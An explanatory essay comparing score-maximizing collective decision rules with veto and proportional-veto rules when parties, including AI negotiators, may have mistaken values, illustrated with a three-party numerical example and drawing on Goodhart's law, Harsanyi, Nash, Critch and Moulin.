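# Vetoes and mutual acceptability compared with maximizing a joint compromise

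## The two kinds of rule and the problem of mistaken values

A collective decision rule turns the judgements of several parties into one outcome that binds them all. Parliaments, treaty conferences and company boards use such rules, as would a group of AI systems that acted for different people and had to agree. Two broad families of rule treat objections differently. An aggregate rule combines the parties' scores into one number per outcome and picks the outcome with the highest number, so a large enough gain to some parties can outweigh a disaster for another. A veto rule lets each party strike out the outcomes it finds catastrophic, however much the others would gain from them, and then chooses among the rest.

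Economists and political theorists have argued over this choice for more than a century, usually assuming that each party is the best judge of its own interests. The choice looks different if the parties' values may be mistaken. An AI system that negotiates for a town works from whatever values its designers managed to write down or train into it. If the designers got something wrong, the system will press for the wrong thing in good faith, and the other parties may or may not have a reason to stop it.

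### Parties, scores and vetoes

Suppose three towns share a reservoir and must agree on a schedule for releasing water. Each sends an AI system to negotiate. A *party* is anyone whose values count in the joint decision, whether a person, a group or an AI system acting for one. The three parties here each score every possible schedule from 0 to 100.

A party's *specified values* are the scores it actually uses. Its *true values* are the scores it would use if its designers had written its values down correctly. A *specification error* is the difference between the two. For example, the fishing town's system might give 95 to a schedule that fills the river in spring. The schedule's true score might be 5, because the spring release floods the hatchery, which the designers left out of the system's values.

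Omissions of this sort are easy to make. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, pictured human values as a sum of a few hundred components, of which a designer copies ten into a machine. The ten copies will each be slightly off. The bigger trouble is everything from the eleventh component onward, which the machine will disregard completely. (Yudkowsky granted that human psychology does not really run on a sum like this.)

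To choose a schedule, the towns could use an *aggregate rule*, such as adding up the three scores for each schedule and taking the largest total. A *veto* is a party's power to remove an outcome whatever the others gain from it. For example, the fishing town can veto a schedule that dries up its harbour, even if the other two towns would double their harvests. A party also needs a standard for using this power, or it could veto everything except its own favourite. The standard is a *catastrophe threshold*, the score below which a party uses its veto. With a threshold of 20, a town vetoes a schedule it scores at 15 but not one it scores at 25.

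The outcomes that no party has vetoed form the *acceptable set*. A schedule with scores of 40, 25 and 70 belongs to it, but if the 25 were 15, the schedule would drop out, even though the total would fall only from 135 to 125. Parties can apply the threshold only to their specified scores, so they can accept an outcome that is bad by their true values (a *false acceptance*) or veto one that is good by them (a *false rejection*).

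The last element is the *default*, which is what happens if the parties agree on nothing. For the towns it might be last year's schedule. The default matters because each party compares any offer with what it would get without a deal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, contains an extreme case, which a note from 2023 credits to Thomas Cederborg. In a bargaining scheme by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one participant picked at random becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of participants sincerely want to make a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If getting nothing counts as 0, the default is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%. Because of this default, they would do better to hand the entire future to the 1% in exchange for being left alone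 with nothing.

### Why a strong optimizer finds the errors

Even rare specification errors can affect a rule that picks the highest-scoring outcome. If a party misjudges one outcome in a thousand, a more or less random choice will rarely land on it. But a long search for high scores will find both outcomes that are good and outcomes whose scores are mistakenly high.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses this amplification of errors as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The survey lists several ways this can happen, two of which matter here.

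The mild one is *regressional*. Suppose true scores follow a bell curve around an average, and errors vary independently around zero by the same amount. An outcome with a specified score 30 points above average is then expected to be only 15 points above average by the true values. Whoever picks it will be disappointed but still better off than with an average outcome, and searching harder still helps.

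The other mechanism, which is much worse, is *extremal*. The search leaves the range in which score and true value are correlated. Yudkowsky's example is an AI trained to make people smile. In ordinary life, smiles are a fair sign of happiness, but the highest possible count of smiles might come from covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. *Embedded Agency* points out that a weak search may never reveal the problem, because it appears only in a region that a strong search reaches.

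Whether more optimization helps or hurts is a question with a mathematical answer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) writes *G* for the intended goal, *M* for the measure that someone optimizes in its place, and *ξ* for the discrepancy, so that

*G* = *M* + *ξ*.

In the terms used above, *G* is an outcome's true score, *M* is its specified score, and *ξ* is the correction that would turn one into the other. Optimizing means keeping only outcomes with *M* > *m* and raising the threshold *m* toward the top of the range. The quantity of interest is E[*G* | *M* > *m*], the expected true score of the outcomes that remain. If it rises to the best value *G* can take, and the measure stays informative as *m* increases, Goodhart's law does not apply. In the strong form of the law, the expected true score falls as *m* increases,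 and under the paper's strict definition it falls to the minimum.

Which of these happens depends largely on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal determines whether a weak or a strong law holds. Under the weak law, over-optimizing is merely useless for the true goal, while under the strong law it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly describes how further optimization first stops helping and then starts to lower the expected true value as the tail of the errors grows heavier relative to that of the goal. An extremely high score is probably deserved if huge errors are much rarer than huge merits, but it is mostly error if huge errors are more common.

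These results do not carry over unchanged to a scale that stops at 100, because such a scale has no tails in the strict sense. The practical worry remains that the outcomes a party scores in the nineties may be mostly misjudged rather than excellent. The party cannot tell the misjudged outcomes from the excellent ones, because if it could, it would not have misjudged them.

### Where the veto comes from

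Rae (1975) traces the ideal of decision by consent from John Locke through the nineteenth century and into economics, where its main source is an 1896 book on taxation by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Wicksell proposed that a parliament should decide on each item of public spending together with the taxes that pay for it, and pass the package only by unanimous vote.

*Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) explains Wicksell's reasoning for requiring unanimous approval. If a project is worth more than it costs, the bill can in theory always be divided so that every party comes out ahead and can vote for it. If no division won everyone's approval, Wicksell took that as proof, and the only possible proof, that the project was not worth its cost. He had a precedent in Sweden, where farmers with no other voice in parliament could veto new taxes. He did not expect his rule to shrink the state, because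 he thought people would drop their bitter opposition to many useful public institutions once they could be sure of never paying more than they had agreed to. In practice he would settle for approximate unanimity or a veto for minorities, though he counted obstruction by a minority with a veto among the dangers to a just system.

Wicksell's test measures benefit by the taxpayer's own estimate. In a passage that *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2006) quotes, he wrote that nobody can complain who receives a benefit "which he himself considers" at least as great as the price. The test protects a taxpayer well from neighbours who want to spend his money, but not from his own misjudgement of what the project will do for him.

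The American economist James Buchanan took up Wicksell's idea. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for him dates his work on unanimous tax and spending decisions to 1949. He and Gordon Tullock made the idea part of a general theory of constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* argues that only strict unanimity on all decisions can assure a person that other people's actions will never impose costs on them. Buchanan and Tullock then weigh this protection against the cost of reaching agreement. The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, adds that a measure can win everyone's consent without benefiting everyone directly. If a factory's smoke fouls the houses around it, a tax on the householders can pay the factory's owners to install a filter, and if the smoke does real damage, some such payment will suit both sides.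 These payments widen the range of outcomes possible under a unanimity rule.

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay reaches a similar asymmetry by a different argument. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and only where those extrapolated wishes agree. Extrapolation is needed because what people ask for can differ from what they want. In the essay's example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B.

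This kind of extrapolation can itself be wrong, so Yudkowsky sets a lower bar for stopping things than for starting them. He calls strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes "coherence", and writes that it "should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence". People need less consensus to avoid a narrow slice of possible futures than a wide one, but more consensus to steer into a narrow slice than a wide one. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to make people today fill their lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to keep them from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

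This is weaker than a veto as defined above, because no single person can remove an outcome. The strength of the opposition counts as well as its size, so a muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a firm one held by 10%. According to the Arbital page, even a small part of the population should be able to stop animals from being hurt if it strongly objects.

Two days after drafting the scheme, Yudkowsky also moved its rules about coherence and influence out of the AI's starting design and into a list of optional extras, because he feared that requiring wide agreement would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He remained more open to a simple veto. He summed up what programmers may do to a running system as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the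 predicted result and answer only yes or no.

Wicksell's veto protects a party from the interests of others, while Yudkowsky's lower bar for stopping is a precaution against errors in the values themselves. A numerical example is the easiest way to examine whether a veto can also guard against those errors.

### An example with three parties

Parties A, B and C score outcomes from 0 to 100, and each has a catastrophe threshold of 20. The scores are illustrative, and they already include any compensation the parties might pay one another.

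| Outcome | Specified scores (A / B / C) | True scores (A / B / C) | On the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30 / 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 / 30 | from the start |
| P | 60 / 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 / 60 | from the start |
| Q | 98 / 75 / 10 | 0 / 75 / 10 | from the start |
| R | 100 / 62 / 55 | 0 / 62 / 55 | added next |
| S | 90 / 90 / 90 | 0 / 0 / 0 | added last |

P is a decent outcome for everybody, and nobody is wrong about it. Q and R are disasters for A, but they score close to perfect on A's specified values. B and C judge both correctly. C gives Q a low score because C fares badly under it, not because of A's mistake. All three parties are wrong about S.

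Party A is a small example of the strong form of Goodhart's law. Its average true score is 18 over all five outcomes, 15 over the four it scores at 60 or more, and 0 over the three it scores at 90 or more.

When the only options are the default, P and Q, the example tests which rules avoid Q. Adding R and then S tests whether any rule can avoid those options using only the specified scores.

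## How rules that maximize a combined score treat one party's error

An aggregate rule uses a formula to combine several scores into one number. Three formulas recur in the literature, and an error in one score affects each differently. In what follows, *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the score that party *i* gives to outcome *x*, and *d*ᵢ is the score it gives to the default.

The *weighted sum* multiplies each party's score by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results:

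Sum(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*).

The *Nash product* multiplies the parties' gains over the default, as the mathematician John Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950):

Nash(*x*) = (*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ(*x*) − *d*ₙ).

It considers only outcomes that no party scores below the default.

The *lowest-score rule* ranks each outcome by the score of whichever party likes it least:

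Lowest(*x*) = the smallest of *u*₁(*x*), *u*₂(*x*), …, *u*ₙ(*x*).

Economists call this rule maximin. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes a similar rule that maximizes the smallest gain over the default rather than the smallest score. The two rules give the same result in the example with parties A, B and C, because all three score the default at 30.

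### The example under each rule

With equal weights, the specified scores give these results:

| Outcome | Sum | Nash product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| P | 180 | 27,000 | 60 |
| Q | 183 | not eligible | 10 |
| R (added next) | 217 | 56,000 | 55 |
| S (added last) | 270 | 216,000 | 90 |

When the menu holds only the default, P and Q, maximizing the sum selects Q over P by 183 to 180, although Q's true total is 85, less than the default's. B and C together give Q 85 points, so Q beats P whenever A scores it above 95, and A mistakenly scores it 98. The Nash product and the lowest-score rule both select P because C dislikes Q for its own reasons, so under those rules A avoids the effect of its mistake by luck.

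R shows what happens without that luck, because B and C can both live with it. R now beats P under both the sum, 217 to 180, and the Nash product, 56,000 to 27,000. A smaller error by A would have the same result. If A gave R a score of 64, when the true score is 0, R would still beat P under either rule.

Only the lowest-score rule keeps P, because R's lowest score is C's 55, however high A scores R. Under this rule, one party's overestimate can never raise an outcome's score above the lowest score the other parties give it. But R would have won if C had scored it just six points higher, at 61. The rule is also very sensitive to underestimates. If A had mistakenly scored P at 50, the rule would have chosen R instead.

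Once S is an option, all three rules pick it. Every party scores S 30 points above P, so any rule that respects a unanimous preference must rank S above P.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The sum does worst in the example, but it has the strongest theoretical argument behind it. The economist John Harsanyi gave that argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) presents his theorem with very little mathematics.

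The theorem concerns prospects, which are possible outcomes with probabilities attached. It assumes that each person's ranking of prospects and the collective ranking all follow expected utility theory, which values a prospect at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. It also assumes ex-ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Harsanyi proved from these assumptions that the collective ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

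The core of the proof is a comparison of two coin tosses. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and the worst either can get is a coconut. In one toss, heads gives both of them the fruit they like and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of the fruit they like either way, so the two tosses are equally good for Ann, equally good for Bob, and by ex-ante Pareto equally good overall. Writing *V* for collective value, expected utility theory then requires

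½*V*(both) + ½*V*(neither) = ½*V*(Ann only) + ½*V*(Bob only).

Setting *V*(neither) to 0 leaves *V*(both) = *V*(Ann only) + *V*(Bob only). Bob gets a coconut whenever Ann alone is lucky, so *V*(Ann only) depends only on Ann's utility, and it works out as that utility times a constant. The constants are the weights. (The proof also needs an assumption that Harsanyi made explicit only in 1992, that one person's outcomes can occur in any combination with another's.)

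*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the result is fairly robust, since small violations of the Pareto principle still lead to something close to a weighted sum. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to Yudkowsky's proposal for a powerful AI. It concludes that anyone who wants to add a term for equality has to give up one of the axioms, and that the intuition in favour of equality is less trustworthy than the axioms.

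It is unclear how much this supports adding up actual scores. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree and give an example. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have about 3.2. Adding utilities therefore ranks the equal outcome higher, although total well-being is 10 in both.

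Specification errors also limit how far the theorem applies. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state it in terms of what is good for each person, which corresponds to the true scores. Ex-ante Pareto is very plausible for true scores, but it recommends S over P when applied to specified scores, because every party is wrong about S. The theorem is therefore a good reason to want the highest sum of true scores, but the parties do not have those scores, and a different option may have the highest sum of specified scores.

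### Whose points count for how much

A sum also needs a common unit. Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that adding utilities requires comparable *differences*, so a gain of 10 points must mean as much for one party as for another. The zero point of each scale does not matter, since adding 50 to all of A's scores raises every option's total by 50. Maximin requires comparable *levels* instead, because it depends on who is worst off. Harsanyi thought that everyday comparisons are mostly of differences, and that people should expect to make significant errors from time to time, particularly when they judge someone from a very different background. AI systems whose designers worked separately may have even less in common.

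An inflated scale gives its owner extra weight under the sum. If A doubles all its scores, Q's lead over P grows from 3 points to 41 (281 against 240), and A's mistake counts twice. Inflated scales can also change the result under the lowest-score rule. If C doubles its scores, R's lowest score becomes B's 62, which beats P's 60, so the rule now selects R instead of P.

Doubling A's scale does not change how the Nash product ranks the outcomes. It doubles A's gain over the default for every outcome, so all the products double. Kıbrıs calls this property scale invariance and notes that both the sum and the egalitarian rule lack it. It protects only against errors that stretch a whole scale. A mistake about one outcome can still change the ranking, because each extra point that A gives R adds 800 to R's product and nothing to P's.

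Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. One way to set them is to rescale each party's scores so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1, and then add the rescaled scores. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024), using weakened forms of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice. One version takes the worst and best outcomes from the options currently available, and the other from all options that could conceivably be available.

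In the example, the menu-based version changes the first result. With the default, P and Q available, it picks P, which scores 2.11, over Q, which scores 2.00. Adding R undoes this improvement, because R scores 2.61 and P scores 2.10. The original choice of Q therefore depended partly on how the parties' scales compared, but both versions choose R when it is available.

### Penalties that gains can outweigh, and vetoes that they cannot

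If a rule adds up the parties' scores, enough small gains can outweigh any loss. Peitler and Schlag discuss a case in which four kindergarten children each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while a fifth child dies of an illness that the alternative would have cured. A sum favors curing the child if the scores reflect how little an extra toy matters to a child who already has a thousand. But the result also depends on how many children gain. On a scale that ran to 1,000, a thousand parties gaining 1 point each would outweigh one party losing 900.

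A veto removes this dependence on numbers. To compare it with a sum, suppose that a rule subtracts a penalty *K* for every party that scores an outcome below its catastrophe threshold:

Sum(*x*) − *K* × (number of parties below their threshold).

In the example, a penalty of 4 is enough to stop Q, since 183 − 4 = 179 and P has 180. If Q gave B ten more points, the penalty would have to exceed 13. Large enough gains to other parties can outweigh any finite penalty, so the penalty becomes a veto only in the limit, as *K* grows without bound.

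When scores are bounded, a large enough penalty can work as a veto. Three parties can never total more than 300 points, so a penalty of 300 is enough. With a thousand parties, the others' scores could easily outweigh that penalty. Absolute vetoes also cause problems when there are many parties. This motivates proportional vetoes, where a coalition's blocking power depends on its size. No penalty of any size affects R, whose lowest specified score is 55.

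The unlimited penalty conflicts with continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory, when outcomes are uncertain. Continuity implies that if a good harvest is better than an ordinary one, and an ordinary one is better than a ruined harbour, then some risk of ruining the harbour is small enough to accept for the sake of the good harvest. With an unlimited penalty, no risk is small enough, so strict vetoes over uncertain outcomes do not fit Harsanyi's assumptions, which include continuity. A town that vetoed any chance of disaster would have to reject every schedule for the reservoir, since each carries a tiny one. In practice, a veto therefore needs a cutoff for probability as well as for the score.

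### The vetoes inside the other two rules

The Nash product multiplies the parties' gains over the default, so it is zero if any party gains nothing, however much the others gain. This acts as a veto at the default. Maximizing a product of positive gains is equivalent to maximizing the sum of their logarithms, and the logarithm of a party's gain falls without limit as the gain approaches zero. The natural logarithm is about 3.4 for a 30-point gain, 0 for a 1-point gain, and about −6.9 for a gain of a thousandth of a point.

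Multiplying gains can give a high score to an outcome that leaves two parties worse off than the default. Suppose an outcome has scores of 10, 10 and 100. Two parties fall 20 points below the default, but their negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so the product is (−20) × (−20) × 70 = 28,000, which is more than P's 27,000. The Nash product is therefore restricted to outcomes that everyone finds at least as good as the default. In the model of bargaining that Kıbrıs describes, this restriction reflects a real power, because an agreement needs everyone's consent and any one party can bring about the default by refusing.

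Nash derived the product from four requirements: the bargainers should not pass up an outcome that is better for both, equal bargainers should get equal results, stretching either bargainer's scale should not change the choice, and removing options that nobody would have chosen should not change it either. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the product still follows if the first requirement is replaced with individual rationality, the requirement that nobody ends up below the default, which a veto lets each party enforce.

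Nash also assumed that each bargainer "can accurately compare his desires for various things", which rules out specification errors. The product's veto also depends on the default. In the example, it is stricter than a catastrophe threshold of 20 because it blocks any outcome that leaves a party at 25. If the default were worth 5 to everyone, the product would no longer exclude Q, although P would still score higher.

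The lowest-score rule amounts to a veto rule with the threshold set as high as possible while leaving something to choose. If all the parties start with a threshold of 0 and raise it together, they strike out each outcome when any party's score for it falls below the threshold. Q drops out when the threshold passes 10, the default when it passes 30 and R when it passes 55. That leaves P, which has the highest lowest score. Engineers apply the same caution when they score an AI's output with several learned models of human preferences (a reward-model ensemble) and use the lowest score.

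All three rules belong to one family, as Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, explain. A number α measures how much the rule dislikes inequality: α = 0 gives the sum, α = 1 gives the Nash product, and as α grows without limit the rule approaches the lowest-score rule. For values other than 1, a standard way to write the family for gains *g*ᵢ over the default is

(*g*₁^(1−α) + *g*₂^(1−α) + … + *g*ₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α).

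In the example, R still beats P at α = 2, 3, 4 and 5, and P moves ahead only at 6, so mild aversion to inequality does not protect A from its own mistake about R.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

A sum with fixed weights runs into another problem when the parties differ in their beliefs as well as their values. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two players who jointly build a machine to act for them. They want its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs.

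In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each scores a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and nothing at 0. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Alice is 90% sure that it will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects a score of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

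No sum with fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob everything, and if it is above 2/3, the robot gives Alice everything. Between those values it always splits the cake. Critch proved that every fixed-weight policy, however it breaks ties at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, leaves at least one player expecting less than 27.

A Pareto-optimal machine instead has to shift its weights, multiplying each player's starting weight by the probability that player had given to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Three such successes in a row would make it 729 times Bob's. The later paper *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) contains the same result. If the players share the same beliefs, their relative weights don't change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

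Critch describes the shifting weights as a way of settling bets. Both players accept the bet because both expect to win, and they cannot both be right. The arrangement is optimal relative to the players' beliefs, but if the cake is in fact equally likely to look red or green, each gets 15 on average, and both would have done better with the even split.

Under Critch's rule, a party gains weight for predicting well, not for having good values. Party A might forecast everything perfectly and still have the wrong score for R, and its mistake would then have more effect as its weight grew. A party with sound values but poor forecasts could lose nearly all its influence, including what it would need to stop a catastrophe.

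A veto keeps its force no matter how often its holder is wrong. This protects the poor forecaster, but it can lower what both parties expect to get. If Alice and Bob could each veto getting no cake, the robot would have to split it, and each would expect 20 instead of 27. Critch's result doesn't include such protections. A policy that serves only Alice also counts as Pareto optimal, and Critch lists the players' fallback options among the things still to be added.

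### What people choose

The arguments for each formula rely on intuitions about particular cases, so Moore and colleagues tested what people choose when the formulas disagree. Participants imagined that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equal-sized groups, and they picked the "best compromise". The proposals would cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or add years of life.

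In one scenario, a proposal saves one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saves every group $51. Maximizing the sum selects the unequal proposal, by 203 to 153, but maximizing the product selects the equal one, by 132,651 to 10,201. When every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, the two rules selected different proposals in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios. When benefits were drawn at random from 1 to 101, they did so about 17% of the time.

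The participants were US workers on the crowdsourcing site MTurk who had passed a test on reading charts. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, who saw the numbers alone, with one of two kinds of chart, or with both charts. Each condition produced 216 answers to the scenarios with conflicts. With numbers alone, 116 answers (54%) matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the sum. With a chart that showed each proposal's sum as an area, which should have made answers matching the sum more common, 165 (76%) matched the product and 26 (12%) matched the sum. Random guessing would have given each about a third.

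The result with numbers alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because even when both formulas recommended the same proposal, participants without charts chose it only 56 times out of 132, not far above chance. With the area chart, they chose it 97 times. Participants also preferred the product to the lowest-score rule where the two disagreed, and to a sum with a deduction for inequality wherever the deduction led to a different choice.

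A defender of sums could reply that someone who wants to maximize total well-being might choose the equal proposal too. The participants were dividing dollars, minutes and years, and the first $51 off a medical bill may matter more than the next $50. The forum post on Harsanyi's theorem warns against drawing conclusions about distributing utility from intuitions about distributing goods.

The experiments also provide little evidence about vetoes. Every proposal benefited every group, even if only by a dollar or a minute, so no group faced a catastrophe or had a reason to refuse. The stated benefits were correct by stipulation, so participants never had to consider that a group might be wrong about what was good for it.

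## How veto rules are defined, and when they leave anything to choose

The simplest veto rule needs no formula for combining scores. It needs only a catastrophe threshold *t*ᵢ for each party *i*:

Acceptable set = all outcomes *x* with *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *t*ᵢ for every party *i*.

In the example with parties A, B and C, the only specified score below the threshold of 20 is C's 10 for Q, so the default and P are the only acceptable options on the first menu. R and S are also acceptable when they become available, because no party scores either below 55.

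This rule needs no common unit, because each party compares its scores only with its own threshold. If A doubled all its scores and its threshold, the same outcomes would be acceptable, whereas doubling A's scores could change which outcome has the highest sum. Whether an outcome is acceptable also doesn't depend on the other outcomes available, so adding R can't make Q acceptable or P unacceptable.

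Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study rules of this kind as a theory of collective consent. Each person in their model scores every option and consents to those on or above a personal line. A threshold rule passes every option that at least a fixed fraction α of the people consent to, so the veto rule above is the case α = 1. They prove that threshold rules are the only ones with four properties. First, the verdict on an option doesn't depend on the other options. Second, it doesn't depend on which people hold which opinions. Third, two options get the same verdict if each person scores them equally. Fourth, an option that passes still passes if one more person consents to it.

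### When the parties strike everything

The acceptable set can be empty, depending on where each party sets its threshold. If A raised its threshold from 20 to 65, it would strike the default and P. C would still strike Q, so nothing would be left on the first menu. If C instead lowered its threshold to 10, Q would become acceptable. Neither change alters any scores. The threshold is another number that a party's designers have to get right, because setting it too high produces false rejections and setting it too low produces false acceptances.

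At least one option is sure to survive if the default is on the menu and every party's threshold is no higher than its score for the default, because then nobody vetoes the default. This doesn't guarantee that anything better than the default survives, though, and the condition fails when the default is a catastrophe for someone. If no option survives in that case, that party isn't protected, because it gets the default anyway.

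Adding parties also leaves fewer options that nobody vetoes. Suppose each party vetoes one option in a hundred, independently of the others. A given option then survives 97% of the time with three parties, but about 5% of the time with 301. If each of the 301 vetoes one option in twenty, an option survives about once in five million. These figures exaggerate the problem, because people tend to dislike the same things and so their vetoes overlap.

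Dong and colleagues used five collections of cases, each combining scores or rankings of the options with a list of the options that each real or simulated voter accepts. In one, annotators ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could flag answers as unacceptable. At least one answer was acceptable to everyone in 175 of the 319 cases. All 60 cases about policies for self-driving cars had a unanimously acceptable option. There was no such option in any of the nine election surveys, the 60 cases from a survey of 301 people about priorities for kidney transplants, or the 600 artificial cases.

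People marked options themselves only in the collections of AI answers and election surveys. For the kidney and self-driving cases, the researchers derived each person's approvals from a model of that person's priorities, and the artificial cases involve no real people. Approval is also a stricter standard than avoiding catastrophe, and a lower threshold would leave more options. The flags on AI answers come closest to a catastrophe threshold, but even there a rule requiring everyone to accept the outcome would have failed 45% of the time.

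### Blocking in proportion to numbers

Limiting the number of vetoes is another way to ensure that an option survives. In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed a procedure in which each voter puts forward one option and the status quo is added to the list. The voters then take turns, each striking the remaining option they like least. Because there is one more option than there are voters, exactly one survives, and no voter ranks it last.

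The example with R added fits this procedure. A would propose R, B would propose Q and C would propose P, with the default as the status quo. If A goes first, it strikes the default. B then strikes P, which it scores at 60, compared with 62 for R, and C strikes Q. R wins, as it does under every other order of turns.

Mueller's procedure works only when the options outnumber the voters by exactly one. Hervé Moulin removed this restriction in 1981 by giving vetoes to coalitions. According to *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023), his principle is that a given fraction of the voters should be able to veto the same fraction of the candidates.

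The exact condition, as Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, write it, involves a coalition *T* and a set *S* of options that every member of *T* prefers to *x*. With *n* parties and *m* options, the coalition blocks *x* if

|*T*|/*n* > 1 − |*S*|/*m*,

where the bars count the members of a set. For instance, a coalition with 30% of the parties can block an outcome if its members agree that more than 70% of the options are better. The *proportional veto core* consists of the options that no coalition can block.

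Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, state the same rule as the number of options a coalition can veto. With *n* parties and *m* options, a coalition of *k* parties can veto ⌈*mk*/*n*⌉ − 1 options, where the brackets mean rounding up. Subtracting one means that all *n* parties together can veto only *m* − 1 options, so they cannot veto every option.

On the first menu, with three parties and three options, this allowance is zero for a single party, one for a pair and two for all three together. C prefers both other options to Q but cannot block it alone, because its share of the parties, |*T*|/*n*, is exactly 1/3 and would need to exceed 1 − 2/3. A and B both prefer Q to P, but they cannot block P because their joint share of 2/3 does not exceed 1 − 1/3. They can block the default, since both prefer P and Q to it. The core is therefore P and Q.

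Adding R changes the allowances to one, two and three. C now prefers three of the four options to Q, and 1/3 exceeds 1 − 3/4, so C can block Q. A and B both prefer Q and R to P, and 2/3 exceeds 1 − 2/4, so together they can block P. A can block the default alone. This leaves only R unblocked, which is a disaster for A by A's true values.

### Vote by veto, turn by turn

Moulin's definition covers every possible coalition, and 30 parties can form more than a billion of them. A procedure that he published in 1982 finds a member of the core without examining any coalition. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, describe a version that works for any number of parties and options:

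1. Every option starts with as many points as there are parties.
2. Every party gets as many strikes as there are options.
3. The parties take turns in an order fixed in advance. On its turn, a party removes one point from the option it likes least among those still standing.
4. An option that runs out of points is out, and the last one standing wins.

With the default, P and Q on the menu, there are nine points and nine strikes. This is what happens if the parties go round in the order A, B, C:

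| Turn | Strike | Default | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | A strikes the default | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | B strikes the default | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | C strikes Q | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | A strikes the default | out | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | B strikes P | out | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | C strikes Q | out | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | A strikes P | out | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | B strikes P | out | out | 1 |

Q is the last option left, and the ninth strike would only remove its final point. If the order is C, A, B instead, C removes Q's last point on turn 7 and P wins. A gets an outcome with a true score of 0 under the first order and 60 under the second.

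There are exactly as many strikes as points, so one point, and therefore one option, always remains before the final strike.

That option is also in the core. Suppose the procedure ends with *x*, but a coalition *T* can block *x* because all its members prefer the options in *S*. While *x* is standing, no member of *T* ever strikes an option in *S*, since *x* is available and the member likes it less. All of the coalition's *m*|*T*| strikes must therefore land on the *m* − |*S*| options outside *S*, each of which starts with *n* points. The coalition cannot remove more points than those options have, so

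*m*|*T*| ≤ *n*(*m* − |*S*|).

Dividing both sides by *mn* gives |*T*|/*n* ≤ 1 − |*S*|/*m*, which contradicts the blocking condition. Ianovski and Kondratev give a version of this argument for Moulin's original procedure, in which parties and options are split into tokens.

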